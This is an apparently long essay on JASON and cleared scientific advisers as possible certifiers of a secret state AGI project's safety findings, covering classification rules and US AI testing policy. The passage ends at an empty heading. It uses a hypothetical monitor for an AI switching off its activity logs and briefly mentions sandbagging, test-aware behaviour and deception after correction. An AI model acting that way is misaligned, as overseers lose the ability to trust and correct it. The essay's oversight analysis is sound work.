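# JASON and cleared scientific advisers as intermediaries between secret AI projects and open science

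## What JASON is and what a scientific intermediary does

JASON is a group of a few dozen American academic scientists who hold security clearances and review secret technical work for the US government. Since 1960, members have spent part of their summers answering questions from defence, energy and intelligence agencies, on subjects including missile defence, ageing nuclear weapons, climate and cybersecurity. Current members choose new ones, which is rare among government advisory bodies.

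A cleared adviser is a scientist outside government who holds a security clearance and reviews secret work on request. The sponsor is the agency that commissions and pays for a study and owns the report. This arrangement is relevant to artificial intelligence because a government might one day run or direct a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, and might keep it secret. Such a state AGI project would produce safety findings, which are results about how an AI system can fail or do harm, or about how well a safeguard works. Researchers elsewhere would want those findings but could not see or check them. Whether cleared advisers could check them and then tell everyone else something useful depends on how secrecy affects science and on what JASON has done, which is narrower than this role would require.

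### Classification, clearance and need to know

To classify information is to mark it officially as information the government will withhold from anyone without permission to see it. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the general rules. An authorised official may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, it falls into one of eight listed categories, and the official can identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure might do. The level depends on how severe that damage would be: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage", and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage".

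Two of the eight categories fit a secret AI project closely: scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. A finding about how an AI system fails is almost by definition about a vulnerability, so the results that outsiders most need are also among the easiest to classify. Officials may not classify information to hide an error or spare an agency embarrassment, nor may they classify basic research with no clear tie to national security. But a member of the public who suspects that an official has broken these rules can't see the material the official judged.

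A security clearance is a judgement that a person is eligible for access to classified information. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes the vetting as a way to establish trustworthiness (GAO, 2025). A clearance alone does not give access to any files, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). Under Obama's order, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know".

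"Need to know" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. It means that someone in the executive branch has determined that a person requires specific information to perform or assist in a lawful and authorised government function. Scientific curiosity does not qualify, nor does a belief that the public ought to be told. Two physicists with Top Secret clearances may not discuss classified material unless both have a need to know it. A cleared adviser's need to know normally comes from a study that a sponsor has commissioned, so in practice the sponsor has a large say in what the adviser sees. For the most sensitive work, senior officials can also create a special access program, which has a short list of permitted people and tighter rules than the classification level alone would require. A state AGI project could well be placed in such a program, and an adviser with a Top Secret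 clearance would then still need to be admitted to it.

A person who paraphrases or restates classified information must carry its markings over into the new text, so an adviser's account of a secret finding stays secret even when it is entirely in the adviser's own words. Before the panel can publish any of it, the text must go through a classification review, in which the government decides which parts to release. Obama's order favours release by requiring authors, "whenever practicable", to put a small amount of classified matter into a separate addendum or prepare a version without it, though that wording leaves considerable discretion. This provision is the basis for the unclassified summary, the public version of a classified report.

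### What a secret programme loses

In open science, researchers publish their methods and data. Rivals repeat the work, sometimes hoping it will fail, and anyone who finds a mistake can say so in print. This checking relies on people whom the researcher did not choose and whose careers do not depend on the result. In secret projects, the need-to-know rule excludes them, and the remaining readers mostly work on the programme, supervise it or fund it.

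Secrecy can cause trouble even when the scientists inside a programme are as good as those outside it, because fewer people are able to catch their mistakes. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) reports that JASON's members see their niche this way. They say that nobody can send classified science out for peer review, and that because small, isolated communities of government scientists do the work, it risks losing touch with reality. Members have an interest in saying so, since it is the argument for hiring them, but the agencies that hire them gave Finkbeiner a similar account. In the agencies' hypothetical example, a director wants a technology that turns out not to work. The agency's own science board is reluctant to kill it and recommends further research. The director suspects the board is being polite, and asks JASON.

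Finkbeiner also describes a real case, in which the army wanted a rail gun, a weapon that uses an electric current to drive projectiles along two metal rails. JASON found that such a gun could outshoot conventional artillery but that making it small enough for a tank would require too many unlikely breakthroughs, and the Pentagon's research office ended the programme.

Replication would be especially awkward for secret AI work. An outside laboratory could repeat a published safety test on its own model, but if the original model is secret, a different result might mean that the test was flawed or only that the two models differ. Someone would have to examine the original model to find out which.

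### How JASON works

JASON began in January 1960, when around 20 physicists, most of them theorists, met to advise a US government still shaken by the Soviet Union's 1957 launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), dates the founding to 1959, and several of the founders did meet that December. The name comes from the Greek myth and is not an acronym.

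A host organisation handles JASON's contracts and administration. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit adviser to the Pentagon, was the first host, and SRI, a research institute in California, took over in the early 1970s. The current host is the MITRE Corporation. It runs several federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are non-profit bodies that work for US agencies under long-term contract.

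Published counts of JASON's membership vary. The Nautilus Institute gives 50 members for 2002, Finkbeiner 30 to 40 for 2011, and POGO about 40 for 2019. Some of the variation may arise because only some counts include older members who stay on as senior advisers. The mix of disciplines has changed more than the size. JASON began with atomic physicists, had added computer scientists, mathematicians and oceanographers by the end of the 1980s, and brought in biologists in the 1990s, when it also ran sessions to teach physicists to sequence DNA. By 2011 only half the members were physicists. The group can therefore take on a new science, but doing so has taken years and caused some acrimony at the start.

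JASON does its main work during a six-week summer study in La Jolla, California. Five to ten sponsors bring questions, which must be well defined, specific, answerable and useful. The answers must be technical, based on equations and arguments from scientific first principles, and JASON does not advise on policy. A Senate committee's request for a review of research on plutonium ageing was too broad for the six weeks available in summer 2019, so committee staff, JASON and the NNSA (the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons) agreed to split it into two phases.

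Members earned $850 a day in 2004, or about $25,000 for a full summer of five-day weeks. Finkbeiner notes that they could make ten times as much by consulting for industry. Their time is a larger sacrifice, since summer is when academics do their own research, and some members come for only four days a week or skip a year. They also get no public credit. In 2019, according to POGO, only the chair and vice-chair acknowledged belonging to the group. The chair, Russell Hemley, spoke publicly for the group that year, and in a radio report carried by WAMC he described the members as leading academics whose clearances let them work on any problem. Given the need-to-know rule, he must have meant any problem a sponsor brings them.

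In 2011, about 40% of JASON's questions came from a changing set of agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security, and the rest came from the Department of Energy, the Pentagon's research office and the intelligence agencies. These sponsors have usually reached JASON through a single umbrella contract, which lets an agency commission a study without negotiating a new one. In its *Conference report to Accompany S. 1790* (2019), the U.S. Congress said it expected the Defense Department to keep one agreement that other federal agencies could also use. The office that holds the contract can also end it, as Pentagon offices tried to do in 2002 and 2019. In 2019, JASON cost about $7 million a year and produced 12 to 15 reports, or roughly half a million dollars a report.

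Most of those reports never reach the public. Finkbeiner puts the classified share at half to three-quarters. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* (2020) similarly says that a majority of JASON's products are either classified or otherwise restricted. The public reports tend to cover subjects that aren't secret. Two from 2020 dealt with secure computing for the Census Bureau and the effect of satellite constellations on astronomy.

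JASON's record is hard to judge because the group does not formally track what happens to its advice, and most of its reports stay inside classified programmes. Outsiders hear mostly anecdotes. Peter Zimmerman, a former arms-control official at the State Department, wrote in 2019 that he had paid JASON $20,000 to review a proposed "hafnium bomb", supposedly a hand grenade with the power of a small atomic weapon. JASON found fatal flaws, and Congress soon ended the programme. This account comes from a satisfied client, and without a record of outcomes, outsiders cannot weigh it against JASON's failures.

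JASON still differs from similar bodies in how it selects its own members. Finkbeiner compares it with the Pentagon's other scientific advisers, whom the department chooses, often from the defence industry. The National Academy of Sciences also elects its own members, but it prefers unclassified work and can take years over a report. The groups closest to JASON in size and speed, such as Britain's Blackett group, advise the sponsors that created them, and those sponsors help choose the members.

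### Advising, certifying and translating

People who propose a "JASON for AI" may have any of three jobs in mind, which a hypothetical example can help distinguish. Suppose a state AGI project has built a monitor, a program that watches for attempts by an AI system to switch off its own activity logs. The project's staff report that the monitor catches 95% of attempts.

A cleared scientist acts as an adviser when, for example, they read a project's test records and privately tell its director that the attempts in the test were too crude to prove much. The director can order a better test or ignore the advice, and nobody outside the project will know which.

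To certify a claim is to state, after seeing the secret evidence, how far that evidence supports it. The audience is now a legislature, a foreign government or the public. The panel might state that the records support the 95% figure for crude attempts but no figure for careful ones. This tells the audience how much to believe while revealing almost nothing about how the monitor works.

Translating means restating a secret finding so that people without clearance can use it. Here the panel would describe the kind of attempt the monitor missed, with enough detail for a university laboratory to look for the same behaviour in its own systems, and would omit anything that identifies the secret system.

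A panel can give private advice, certify a claim or translate a finding without doing the other two. A certificate may be a single sentence with no usable science in it, and an agency can translate a finding with no outsider vouching for it. Private advice goes to a sponsor who holds the same evidence and can argue back. A certificate goes to people who can check none of the evidence, so they have to judge the panel by who sits on it, who picked them, what they saw and who edited the text. Anonymous membership therefore does a certificate a lot of harm, though it does little to private advice. Translation gives readers something they can test, which restores a little of the open criticism that secrecy removed. It also discloses the most, so security officials are likely to resist it hardest.

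JASON's founders set it up to advise, and a 1967 report shows how effective its advice can be and how little of it reaches the public. Several members, alarmed by talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, wrote a secret study of what would happen if the United States used them. Seymour Deitchman, who spent 28 years at the Institute for Defense Analyses, later said that to his knowledge the talk stopped after the report. As advice, the report may have been as consequential as anything JASON has done, but the public could not read it until 2002.

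JASON has certified or translated secret work only with a sponsor's permission. Congress ordered its study *Plutonium Aging* (2026), whose unclassified summary bore a notice restricting it to the NNSA and its contractors. The NNSA published the summary that August but withheld the full report, according to Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (2026). JASON's refusal to address policy would at least suit it to certification. A panel modeled on JASON could take on the technical question of how far the test records support a claim about a monitor. It would leave others to decide whether the system is safe enough to run, because that question is not purely technical.

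To certify and translate the findings of a state AGI project, a panel would first have to agree with the sponsor on which findings need outside certification and on the exact question to be answered, because need-to-know access is granted for a defined piece of work. It would then choose its scientists and get them cleared, examine the secret evidence, and write an unclassified summary that can pass classification review. The panel's independence needs protection throughout, especially once the sponsor has seen an answer it dislikes. Before any of this starts, the members should know what they are free to do if officials withhold or misstate the findings.

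## Deciding which secret AI findings need outside certification

The US government already keeps some findings about AI systems secret. Its choices so far give an idea of what a state AGI project would hold back and which claims outsiders would most want a cleared panel to check.

### What Executive Order 14409 covers

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Most of it concerns defending computer networks against AI-assisted hacking. In section 3, he gave three agencies 60 days to set up a system for testing the most capable AI models. The agencies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks.

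The classified part of the regime is a process for benchmarking AI models, which means scoring them on a fixed set of tasks. It measures "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The three agencies jointly build the process and work out the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. Under the voluntary part, a company can ask whether a model it is developing meets the definition. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and help to choose those partners. Trump added that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

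One clause directs the agencies to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", which could give outside scientists access to them. The order does not define "researchers" or "as appropriate", and it creates no right enforceable in court. In a letter, Senator Ted Budd took the order to mean that the NSA's director decides when to share (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). That reading is possible, but the director's decision seems to be about the threshold, and the sharing clause does not specify who decides. The usual rules on clearance and secrecy would still bind a researcher who received a classified assessment. The clause could help a cleared panel argue for access, but it would not help the panel publish anything.

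There is a sound reason for some of this secrecy. Hickok (2026) concedes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that an adversary who saw the benchmark could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. But Hickok objects that the secrecy extends much further. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Academic researchers and smaller companies cannot learn how the agencies set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. The danger of exposing the benchmark's tasks does not obviously justify this further secrecy.

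Other governments publish a good deal about the same kind of measurement. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its narrow cyber tasks into four difficulty levels and runs "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. AISI has published descriptions of both methods and results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### The halt to CAISSI's reports

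CAISSI, called CAISI until 2026, is the AI testing center at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, though two people familiar with the center told Transformer that testing continued as before.

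Senator Budd, a Republican, objected on 26 June. Budd supported the NSA's involvement and wanted the two agencies to work together, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISSI had done useful work in exposing security flaws in Chinese models. In the letter, Budd asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible". Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August, citing reports that CAISSI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The administration's own AI Action Plan had directed the center to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna asked for the specific justification for blocking the evaluations.

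Both letters describe an instruction to stop publishing the reports, and neither mentions a decision to classify them. An instruction to stop publishing is in some ways harder to contest than classification, because Obama's ban on classifying information to hide errors or embarrassment does not apply when an agency declines to publish an unclassified report. If a panel negotiated only over classification review, its summary could go unpublished even if the panel won every argument about secrecy.

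The voluntary framework is secret as well. On 4 August, the day officials went through the draft with technology companies, Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reported that the framework covers only closed models, whose inner workings the developer keeps private. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had since asked for its release.

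On 1 September, the non-profit group Protect Democracy filed a freedom-of-information suit against two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The group sought the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement. The government soon produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all of the substance blacked out and learned little except that two White House technology officials had taken part in the discussion.

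Officials gave a fuller answer on 30 October. They had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). A list sent with the letter describes the records. One is the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order on AI security, which officials identified as the record covering legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government cited national security, commercial confidentiality and legal privilege, among other grounds. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

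For a certifying panel, secrecy about the framework may matter more than secrecy about any single test score. If a panel announced that a model fell below the government's threshold, readers who did not know what the threshold was, or what followed from crossing it, would learn almost nothing. The panel would need the sponsor to publish the question and the standard, even if the evidence stayed secret.

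By November there were also doubts about CAISSI's independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites two former officials who said the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might soften or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others thought closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. The evidence is thin, since both officials spoke anonymously and the report gives no example of an altered finding. CAISSI is certainly weak, though. One director lasted days in April and the next resigned after about three months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. Its annual allocation is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer points out that no federal agency or AI company has a legal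 duty to listen to it.

The center has kept publishing some research, so the Associated Press's report that it had stopped is too strong. In July the center and its British counterpart released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with CAISSI, as described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On 24 November NIST released a draft for public comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred term for AI, and "uplift" is the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows.

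CAISSI still publishes on methods and on at least one foreign model. None of these three publications is a CAISSI assessment of an American model, and the text of the Kimi K3 report gives scores for American models only as a group. If the pattern holds, a state AGI project's findings about its own systems would be the last to be published.

### Outside experts in a state AGI project

Executive Order 14409 set up a regime for testing private companies' models, and outsiders can learn far more under it than they could about a state AGI project. The companies own the models, and they can publish their test results and invite other testers. Transformer notes that the safety documents for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found. Taking part is voluntary, however, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*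 (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. In a state AGI project the coverage would be complete, because the government would control the models and all the records. But the government could classify those records, and it might never release a model for anyone else to probe.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a scenario in which the US government brings AGI development into a single project under its direct control, without taking a position on whether this would be wise. The paper draws on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance. Its most ambitious proposal for outside expertise is a civilian-led board of technical experts whose decisions would bind the project.

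Congress would give this board the power to approve or forbid the training of larger models and the use of new models inside the project. Members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors. At set checkpoints, such as before training starts or before a model gains access to more systems, the project would stop unless the technical teams convinced a supermajority of the board that going ahead was safe.

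Hastings-Woodhouse wants binding votes for two main reasons. Current tests are unreliable, partly because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so somebody has to judge how far to trust a good result. And a project racing a foreign rival will be tempted to resolve doubts in favour of continuing. An episode from the Manhattan Project suggests that advice alone may not counter that temptation. In 1945 a panel of four physicists advised the Interim Committee, which counselled the president on nuclear energy, but the physicists were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. Many of the project's scientists later disagreed with the panel's consensus on using the bomb against Japan.

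Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as a more instructive model than the Interim Committee. The board has up to five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, who must by law be respected experts in nuclear safety. The Energy Department must let them into its nuclear weapons facilities and respond to their recommendations, though it may reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse would go further and let an AGI board say no. The paper's closest analogy for that power is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members set binding policies on reactor safety.

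That seems right for controlling the project, but it makes the board a poor choice for certifying the project's claims to the public. Members who have voted to train a system have a stake in everyone believing that the vote was sound. Hastings-Woodhouse makes a related argument elsewhere in the paper, citing a 1983 National Research Council report that distinguishes estimating a risk from deciding what to do about it. The decision involves value judgements, which can distort the estimate, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants a separate team inside the project that only estimates risk. The same reasoning favours a certifying panel with no vote on what the project does next.

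The paper also proposes internal auditors who would check whether staff follow the safety rules and whether the rules work. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, already have the power to demand records. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the department must publish those reports within 60 days, minus anything that might threaten national security. An AGI project run as a defence contract could fall under the same oversight. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that existing inspectors have the technical knowledge to test an AI project's safety practices, and suggests appointing a special inspector general with that knowledge. The public would then get regular reports, but the government would edit them first.

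Officials running such a project would have serious reasons to admit few outsiders. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that companies may be unable to protect model weights from well-resourced states without government help. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Each additional person with access adds to the risk of a leak. The project might also have hired most of the people who understand its systems, which would leave few independent experts to admit.

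A panel can ease the conflict by separating the information it needs from the information a thief would want. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly suggests that research on verifying international AI agreements could sit outside the core project, under lighter clearance rules, because it is less sensitive and does not depend on the secret models. Safety findings also differ in sensitivity, roughly according to the kind of claim each one makes.

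### Four kinds of claim

JASON's main study season lasts six weeks, so a similar panel could not certify everything a large project produced. It should concentrate on findings that outsiders will act on but cannot check, especially when the project benefits from being believed. Outsiders have less reason to doubt a project that reports the failure of its own safeguard, although an office seeking a bigger budget might exaggerate a danger.

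A claim about a measured capability states what a system can do when testers try to get the most out of it. To support one, a project needs to show the tasks, the computing budget and every attempt, including the failures. The Kimi K3 assessment shows how much detail this takes. The testers gave the model ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. The report also lists ways the exercise was easier than a real attack, including the lack of active defenders. On 41 separate tasks involving flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

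A success rate measured over a few attempts is imprecise. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. A panel would have to report that range, or readers might take "one in ten" as the model's true success rate. Claims that a system cannot do something are even harder to support, because a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. These are also the claims that most need certification, since outsiders would find them reassuring but could not test them.

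Publishing a capability measurement reveals a great deal, because it shows what the system can do. The Kimi K3 report partly avoids this for the strongest American models by giving their group average, 28.5 steps. A state AGI project with one leading system couldn't hide that system's result in an average. The panel could instead certify only that the system falls above or below a published threshold. That would still reveal something about its capability, and the public would need to know what the threshold means.

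Test results here describe how a system or safeguard behaved under particular conditions. For example, the British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop software attacks. DualChem produced both capability findings and test results. Its 600 questions concern chemistry that could be used for good or bad ends. Models answered about half of them correctly, which is a capability. They also answered most of the questions they had themselves flagged as potentially dangerous, which is behaviour.

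A bad test result can be simple to prove. If a monitor is supposed to catch every attempt to switch off an activity log, one authenticated record of a missed attempt refutes the claim. The value of a good result depends on how well the test represents the attempts that matter. A monitor that caught 95% of attempts may have faced only crude ones, and if the project tried just 20, the true rate even for those could be as low as 75%. The panel would therefore want to see how the testers designed and graded the attempts, and whether the system had met similar ones in training.

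A test result usually reveals less about a system's general abilities than a capability score does, but it can show an attacker where a safeguard is weak. Publishing the questions can ruin the test, because developers may train later models on them. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that keeping the DualChem data away from models was essential to trusting the results. A panel could publish the type of attempt, the number of trials and the outcome while keeping the individual tasks secret. It should put most of its effort into certifying passes, though failures are often worth translating.

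A safety case combines many such results into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. A project might argue that its system can work on internal research because it has no outside network connection, the monitor catches attempts to tamper with the logs, and staff respond to alerts within minutes. The panel would have to check each premise and whether the conclusion follows from them. If three independent premises are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is only about 86%. The argument also goes out of date when the project changes the setting, for instance by connecting the system to another network.

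Nuclear regulators can judge a safety case against a number, since reactor designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. AI has no agreed figure like this, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. For now, a panel should expect to certify parts of a safety case and say which parts lack enough evidence. Others would decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

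A safety case reveals the limits of a system's capabilities if it is based on the system lacking some dangerous ability, and it reveals the system's defences if it is based on safeguards. Publishing only the conclusion reveals hardly anything, but readers then have to take it entirely on trust. Outside certification is most valuable when only the conclusion is published, but that is also when the panel is most likely to overstate what it knows.

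The last kind of claim concerns an alignment method, a technique for making an AI system behave as its developers intend. Good evidence would show that the method works on models of different sizes and in situations unlike those in training. It would also rule out that the method merely hides the problem. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research in which hasty attempts to correct bad behaviour led to deception instead. One impressive demonstration on the secret system would establish little of this.

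Researchers can often describe an alignment method without describing the system they developed it for. If the method also works on a small public model, the project could publish it with a demonstration on that model and disclose very little about its own capabilities. Security officials might still object that a method which makes AI systems more obedient also makes them more useful to a rival. A published method needs less certification than the other claims, because other laboratories can try it. The panel would only have to check whether the method also worked on the secret system, since those laboratories can't test that themselves.

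The panel and the sponsor should therefore settle the kind of claim to be certified when they write the question, since the wording will determine what the panel can see. A sponsor who asks only whether the monitor's 95% figure is correct can supply the test records and withhold the safety case that relies on them. Before accepting that question, the panel should find out what officials intend to decide based on the figure.

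## Choosing the scientists and getting them cleared

Once the panel and the sponsor have agreed on a question, someone has to choose the scientists who will answer it. Checking the test records of an AI monitor takes researchers who have designed such tests themselves and have no obligations to the project. They also need clearances before they can read any files. Few people meet all these conditions, so whoever chooses them has a lot of influence over the answer.

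### Four ways to form a panel

JASON's management, which appoints itself, invites all new members. According to Finkbeiner, members can stay as long as they like unless management asks them to leave. An agency can't directly choose a friendlier panel, as the Pentagon's research office found in 2002 when it tried to name three members. Sponsors have some indirect influence. For example, Gerald Joyce, the incoming head in 2011, planned to list each member's expertise as keywords and ask regular sponsors which ones they needed most.

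JASON's own members are best placed to stack the group, and they may choose people like themselves. In 2011 only 10% of members were women, and Joyce, a member for 14 years, had served less than the median time. Long-serving members can remember what an agency tried decades ago, but they leave few openings for people from a new field.

JASON's members already hold clearances, and sponsors can use its umbrella contract instead of negotiating their own. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a report from the legal think tank LawAI, examines how the government could call up AI experts in a crisis. Its interviewees estimated that an agency can place an order under an existing umbrella contract within weeks, or two months at most, while a new contract takes several months or more. But a question that comes up in September may have to wait for JASON's next summer study. Sponsors pay for each study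 separately, so JASON has no income of its own if they stop requesting them.

The Defense Science Board, founded in 1956, gave the Pentagon far more control. The defense secretary appointed up to 45 members for terms of one to four years and could renew the appointments annually. A secretary who disliked a report could later decline to reappoint the people who wrote it. The board could move quickly because it could set up a task force of members and outside consultants whenever the department asked. The department normally paid members only their travel costs.

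In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it was merging the board with another advisory body to form the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board, which still had no formal charter in February. An agency that can abolish an advisory board with a press release doesn't need to fill it with sympathetic members. For AI, the equivalent of the department's many defence-industry advisers would be people who work for AI developers or own shares in them.

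The sponsor of an FFRDC chooses the center, and the center's managers choose the staff. This makes it harder for the sponsor to pick individuals, though the managers know that the sponsor decides whether to renew the contract. LawAI calls these centers "the path of least resistance" because they already have government contracts and an unusually high proportion of cleared staff, but it doubts that they have enough AI experts to meet the government's needs on their own.

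The National Academies are non-profit bodies that advise Congress and federal agencies on science. They form a new committee for each study. A federal agency usually pays for the study, but the Academies choose the members, who are unpaid. Under a 1997 law, the Academies must publish the members' names and short biographies and invite public comment, and an agency may not use the advice of a committee that it managed or controlled. These rules make an Academies committee the hardest of the four to stack in secret. It is also the slowest, and the Academies prefer unclassified work.

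A certifying panel would do best to choose its own members, as JASON does, and then publish their names, as the Academies must.

### The proposal to use FFRDCs

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on 9 October 2026, Mingyan Liu proposes a quicker solution for the testing regime that Executive Order 14409 created. The Defense Department would appoint FFRDCs as third-party assessors. Liu objects that the NSA's director currently helps set the classified standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake.

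The director must first consult other officials. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, lists the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser among them. All of them work for the same president, so Liu is right that the order provides no outside check. The NSA also wants a large role. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, August 2026) describes the agency's part in the voluntary testing program, though the NSA's deputy director would not name the companies taking part.

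Under Liu's proposal, which is modelled on the federal program for approving cloud-computing services (FedRAMP), an FFRDC would act as an intermediary between the developers and the agencies, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. Liu names four suitable centers, all of which have worked on AI and cybersecurity: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Liu accepts that another step would take time and money but considers this manageable because the centers already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

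Liu also argues that the centers would be independent of the developers. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on fees from the companies whose models they would assess. This independence would fix a weakness in current practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select.

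But the centers depend on the government instead. Liu counts their working relationships with the agencies that run the benchmarking as a qualification, but the NSA sponsors one of the four, the Center for Communications and Computing. If that center thought the NSA had drawn its threshold badly, it would have to say so to its main customer. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, which proposes a new FFRDC for the Commerce Department, lists as an advantage that a long partnership with a sponsor "ensures alignment". Alignment is useful when a laboratory helps an agency do its work, but it is a drawback in a body that has to tell the public whether the agency's claims are true.

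Liu's plan would still be an improvement for private companies' models, because the center's funder would be separate from the developer. In a state AGI project, the state would be both, so a center that took no money from companies would still depend on the developer for funding.

### What JASON got right and wrong about AI

An independent panel also has to be good at the science, and JASON has a public record on AI. In 2016 the Pentagon's research and engineering office asked JASON how far the field had come towards AGI. Its report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), is unclassified, so anyone can compare its judgements with what happened next.

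Much of the report is about deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on huge numbers of examples. JASON found that such networks already outperformed typical people at recognising faces, objects and speech. But it judged them weak on what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, accountability and verifiability. A network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers learned in training, so nobody can know how it will respond to every input. Two networks that learn the same job in different ways will probably disagree about rare cases.

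JASON illustrated the problem with a published experiment. A network correctly identified a photograph of a panda, with 57.7% confidence. The experimenters then added a faint pattern that did not visibly change the picture, and the network identified it as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. JASON advised the Pentagon to test AI systems outside the range of behaviour it expected from them. When its sponsor asked whether anyone could verify that AI agents would do what people wanted, JASON replied that such verification was "immature".

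That part of the report remains accurate. Developers still can't predict how a network will respond to every input, and Hastings-Woodhouse's argument for a board with binding votes starts from the premise that today's tests are unreliable.

JASON did much worse on AGI. It wrote that most computer scientists saw the supposed "existential threats" from AI as "at best uninformed". It saw no sign of a revolution in AGI, thought deep learning might affect the subject only modestly, and told the Pentagon to keep its AGI research small. Five months later, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and deep learning turned out to be the way to build general-purpose systems. A single model can now write software, answer questions in most academic subjects and attack a simulated company network. Many leading AI researchers now take seriously the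 fears that JASON dismissed.

Many experts made the same mistake. JASON quoted a panel of prominent AI researchers, convened by a Stanford project, who had also found no imminent threat. But JASON hedged in places. It noted that no existing system could discuss whether a passer-by in a picture of a street musician was about to leave a tip, but thought that deep learning might manage it with enough data on human behaviour.

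The list of people who briefed JASON may explain part of the error. Of the 17 speakers, nine came from universities, seven from government and only one, Peter Norvig of Google, from a company. Yet JASON itself found that a growing share of the leading research required data and computing power that only large organisations had. It also heard from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who was already warning about advanced AI, so it must have known the opposing view. JASON could not determine where the field was going by its usual method of arguing from first principles, so it went with the majority view.

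A certifying panel would not normally need to make forecasts, and JASON did its best work when it examined how existing systems worked. Even so, the panel should include people who have trained and tested large models themselves.

### Experts without ties to a developer

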